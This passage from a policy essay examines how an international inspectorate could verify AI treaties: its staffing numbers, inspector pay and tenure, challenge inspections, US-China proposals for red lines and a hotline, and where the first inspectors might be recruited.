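The rule would require a lot of staff. The imagined hall with 100,000 chips passes 10²² operations in about four minutes, so many fairly ordinary jobs would need approval. If there were 2,000 such runs a year worldwide, and two inspectors spent two days on the code and data for each, the reviews would take 8,000 inspector-days, 16 times the 500 in the reference case. That is 38 people working 210 days a year, not counting travel. The technical body would keep a list of approved training techniques, which should make routine cases faster because inspectors would mainly look for anything not on it.

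A government could also abuse the rule by sending its inspectors late to delay its rival's companies. The treaty could set a deadline, after which an inspector from a third country could approve the run. But if no such inspector were available, the governments would again have to choose between stopping honest work and letting runs go ahead unchecked.

Challenge inspections would add to the inspectors' work. The draft allows up to 20 a year on each party's territory. If each took five inspectors five days, the maximum number in the United States and China would require 1,000 inspector-days a year. The inspected country and the country requesting the inspection must both approve the team, from lists prepared in advance. The lists would need to be long in case a host rejected the most experienced inspectors, as Iran did.

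The technical body could also reduce the number of sites it has to watch. If chips are in too many buildings to monitor, it can require governments to consolidate them, and it could ask for every site to be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Keeping one inspector on duty at each site at all times takes about five people, so merging the 93 sites into 60 would save about 170 inspectors. Merging would also be expensive for the owners and might take years, because the relocated chips would need new space and power. MIRI adds that fewer, larger sites are easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement, though the host government may not see that as an advantage.

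### An agency that starts without inspectors

Belfield proposes building up to inspections gradually. Government AI safety institutes would first test new models and then share their methods and data. Governments would use international AI summits to turn the best methods into common standards, and an agency would check compliance remotely, starting with whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Trial visits to data centres would come last, and could be limited to looking at randomly chosen chips and racks in the largest clusters to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

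By the time this agency needed inspectors, governments would have employed AI specialists for years and would know which of them were good. But this approach takes time. Belfield notes that the IAEA agreed its model text for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities go through a cycle every 6 to 24 months. At that rate, if an AI agency took as long as the IAEA, between six and 26 cycles would pass before its inspectors had standard terms of access.

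Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls, and Western fears of espionage. The agency's members would then sell advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This could work well with a country such as Saudi Arabia, which has to import its chips. But it would do little to reassure the United States about China, since the agency would have no right to enter Chinese data centres and China is developing its own chip industry.

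An agency could also inspect regulators instead of companies. Belfield contrasts his plan with a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify whole countries, much as international bodies do in aviation and shipping. A very small staff could do this. If the 93 sites were in ten countries, five reviewers could spend ten days with each national regulator every year, using all 500 inspector-days in the reference case. They would learn whether a regulator was competent and had enough people. But a government hiding a training run would probably have its regulator's help, so this approach is much better at catching careless countries than dishonest ones.

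### Red lines and a hotline

In September 2026, an American expert, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, and a Chinese expert, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, made proposals that need no inspectorate. Both belong to a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of which uses of AI in national security should be acceptable.

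*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes proposals from Sisson and Jiang. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. The report mentions no inspectors, site visits or body that would rule on violations. Neither government has publicly endorsed the ideas, according to the report.

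Leaving out inspectors makes sense for these rules, because the victim of a cyberattack may well notice it and would mainly need to know whether the other government had ordered it. The hotline would require a few duty officers with the authority to answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would give its officers that authority. Chinese officials didn't take American calls when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, and she thinks they avoid talking until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

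The same habit would cause trouble for an inspectorate. Under MIRI's draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern about a possible violation and five days to explain itself. An official in Beijing could probably acknowledge a message in time, but a real explanation of why 8,000 chips had been running over a weekend might take longer than five days, even if the reason was innocent.

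The two governments also assign responsibility for AI differently. The Straits Times reports that in China's foreign ministry, AI is a formal responsibility of the arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for it, including the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council. Two-party treaties have nearly always relied on national inspection teams, so the American government would have to decide which of these agencies hires the inspectors and which reads their reports. An intelligence agency would bring the most relevant experience, but choosing one would give China good reason to treat every inspector as a spy.

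No official body is preparing for this yet. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no means of verification or enforcement, and considers them voluntary measures to build confidence. As a modest measure of that kind, the two countries could train a few inspectors together before there is anything to inspect.

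### What inspectors earn

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the lowest-paid of these engineers would earn almost four times as much as the highest-paid inspectors. The older agencies had less trouble hiring because fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical specialists.

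Governments could afford to close much of the pay gap. Paying a hundred inspectors $1 million each instead of $130,000 would cost an extra $87 million a year, about 1 per cent of what xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost to build. Public pay scales are a harder problem than the expense, because a finance ministry may refuse to pay an inspector several times as much as the minister. Some specialists would accept less because they worry about AI or like the work, but an inspectorate that relied on this might recruit mostly people whom the companies regard as opponents.

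An inspectorate would have few specialists to choose from. MIRI's draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, based largely on the lists of contributors to their models. It also quotes David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing power to build a frontier model. An inspectorate doesn't need anyone from that group, just as an auditor doesn't need to be able to run the company, but it does need some people who can read unfamiliar training code and recognise a new method. Recruiting 50 of them from the leading companies would mean attracting 1 per cent of the estimated 5,000 researchers.

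How hard it would be to recruit specialists depends on the agreement. The one MIRI proposes would ban much of the research that now pays well, and MIRI expects that some researchers could lose their jobs. It mentions the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. An AI inspectorate could hire some of the displaced AI researchers. The kind of agreement that governments would accept most easily, one that only requires companies to declare their large training runs, may be the hardest to staff because the companies would keep competing for the same specialists.

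Rules against conflicts of interest would also put people off. A specialist who could earn $500,000 a year at a company gives up about $1.1 million by working as an inspector for three years at $130,000 a year. If the inspectorate then bars them from working at AI companies for two years and they earn nothing in that time, they lose another $1 million. But without such a rule, an inspector might be lenient with a company where they hoped to work next. The inspectorate could pay former inspectors during the waiting period, which would cost less than losing half the team to a company.

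Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, and say the organisation already loses experience as a result. Under the same cap, an inspectorate of 100 people that hired at a steady rate would lose at least 14 a year, and its staff would have at most three and a half years of experience on average. If new inspectors took a year to train, about one in seven would be in training at any time.

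The case for a cap on tenure is stronger in AI than in chemistry, because someone who left a laboratory seven years ago could be many generations of models behind. But an inspector's other skills last much longer, such as noticing that a log looks too tidy or that a host always has an excuse for keeping the same room locked. It would make sense to let people who mainly do site checks stay as long as they want, and to hire specialist model assessors for two or three years at a time.

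### How to manage with few specialists

Those two kinds of work could have separate grades and pay. Suppose 80 of 100 inspectors count chips, check seals and trace cables for $105,000 a year, and 20 assess code and models for $1 million. Salaries would total $28.4 million a year, compared with $100 million if everyone earned the higher salary. The American team at Votkinsk was also mostly technicians.

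Having generalists inspect sites and call in specialists when needed looks like the most useful of the available remedies for a shortage of specialists, because much of an inspection doesn't require a machine-learning engineer. But the specialists would be few and easy to identify, so a host would know whom to reject or try to recruit. Site inspectors would also have to know enough to tell when to call a specialist.

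Governments and research institutes could lend specialists while continuing to pay them. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China would provide auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies. Secondment is quick and avoids the problem of international pay scales. Between two countries it does little harm to trust, because each side already knows that the inspectors work for the other. In an agency with many members, it could repeat the trouble UNSCOM had in Iraq with specialists on loan from governments. The United States and China could also lend the most experts, so smaller states might come to see the agency as belonging to those two countries. To limit this, the agency could let borrowed specialists give technical opinions but have its own employees write the findings.

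National laboratories could do some of the analysis. Nuclear inspectors send their swabs away to be analysed, so the inspection team doesn't need every kind of expert. AI evidence is harder to send away. MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and it would have the technical body's officials test models at the body's own premises or in monitored data centres. A national laboratory would therefore have to send its experts to the evidence. Laboratories could help more before an inspection, by building tools and letting new inspectors practise on a model whose owners had deliberately hidden something.

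AI tools could do much of the reading, but the number of specialists needed would still depend on how many false alarms the tools raise. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 computing jobs a day, and an AI system flags one in 200 as suspicious. If inspectors spend half an hour on each of the 50 flagged jobs, the work fills just over three eight-hour shifts a day, which takes about five full-time inspectors. If the system flagged only one in 2,000, one inspector working half time could manage, though a less sensitive system would probably miss more violations. The inspectorate could test how well the system detects violations by adding invented ones to a copy of the records and counting how many it finds.

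### Where the first inspectors could come from

AI safety institutes are the most obvious source of people who can assess models. In 2024, Belfield listed ten countries and the European Union as members of an international network of these institutes. China wasn't a member, but he wrote that it had committed to setting up its own institute. The British and American institutes had agreed to explore staff exchanges and to run at least one joint test. Such exchanges and tests are a natural way to find out who works well in a foreign team. An exchange with a Chinese institute would be even more valuable, because both governments would eventually have to approve the inspectors.

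These institutes had experience testing models, but that didn't give them a right to enter buildings. In Belfield's plan, national regulators would gain that right only after companies had got used to reporting their large data centres and training runs. Voluntary promises gave even less access. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies promised to publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities. Anyone can check whether a company has published its policy, but the promise doesn't entitle anyone to check whether the company follows it.

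Some other industries already have inspectors with a legal right to enter sites, such as the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. These inspectors know how to work alongside a company while staying independent of it, which a machine-learning engineer would have to learn. An AI inspectorate could hire some of them for site checks and teach them what a rack of AI chips should look like.

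Belfield also suggests a register of advanced chips, which could start with reports from six companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Auditors would make random visits to factories, suppliers and data centres to check whether the chips were where the register listed them. Countries could start this at home without waiting for a treaty, which would give auditors years of practice at an international inspector's most common task.
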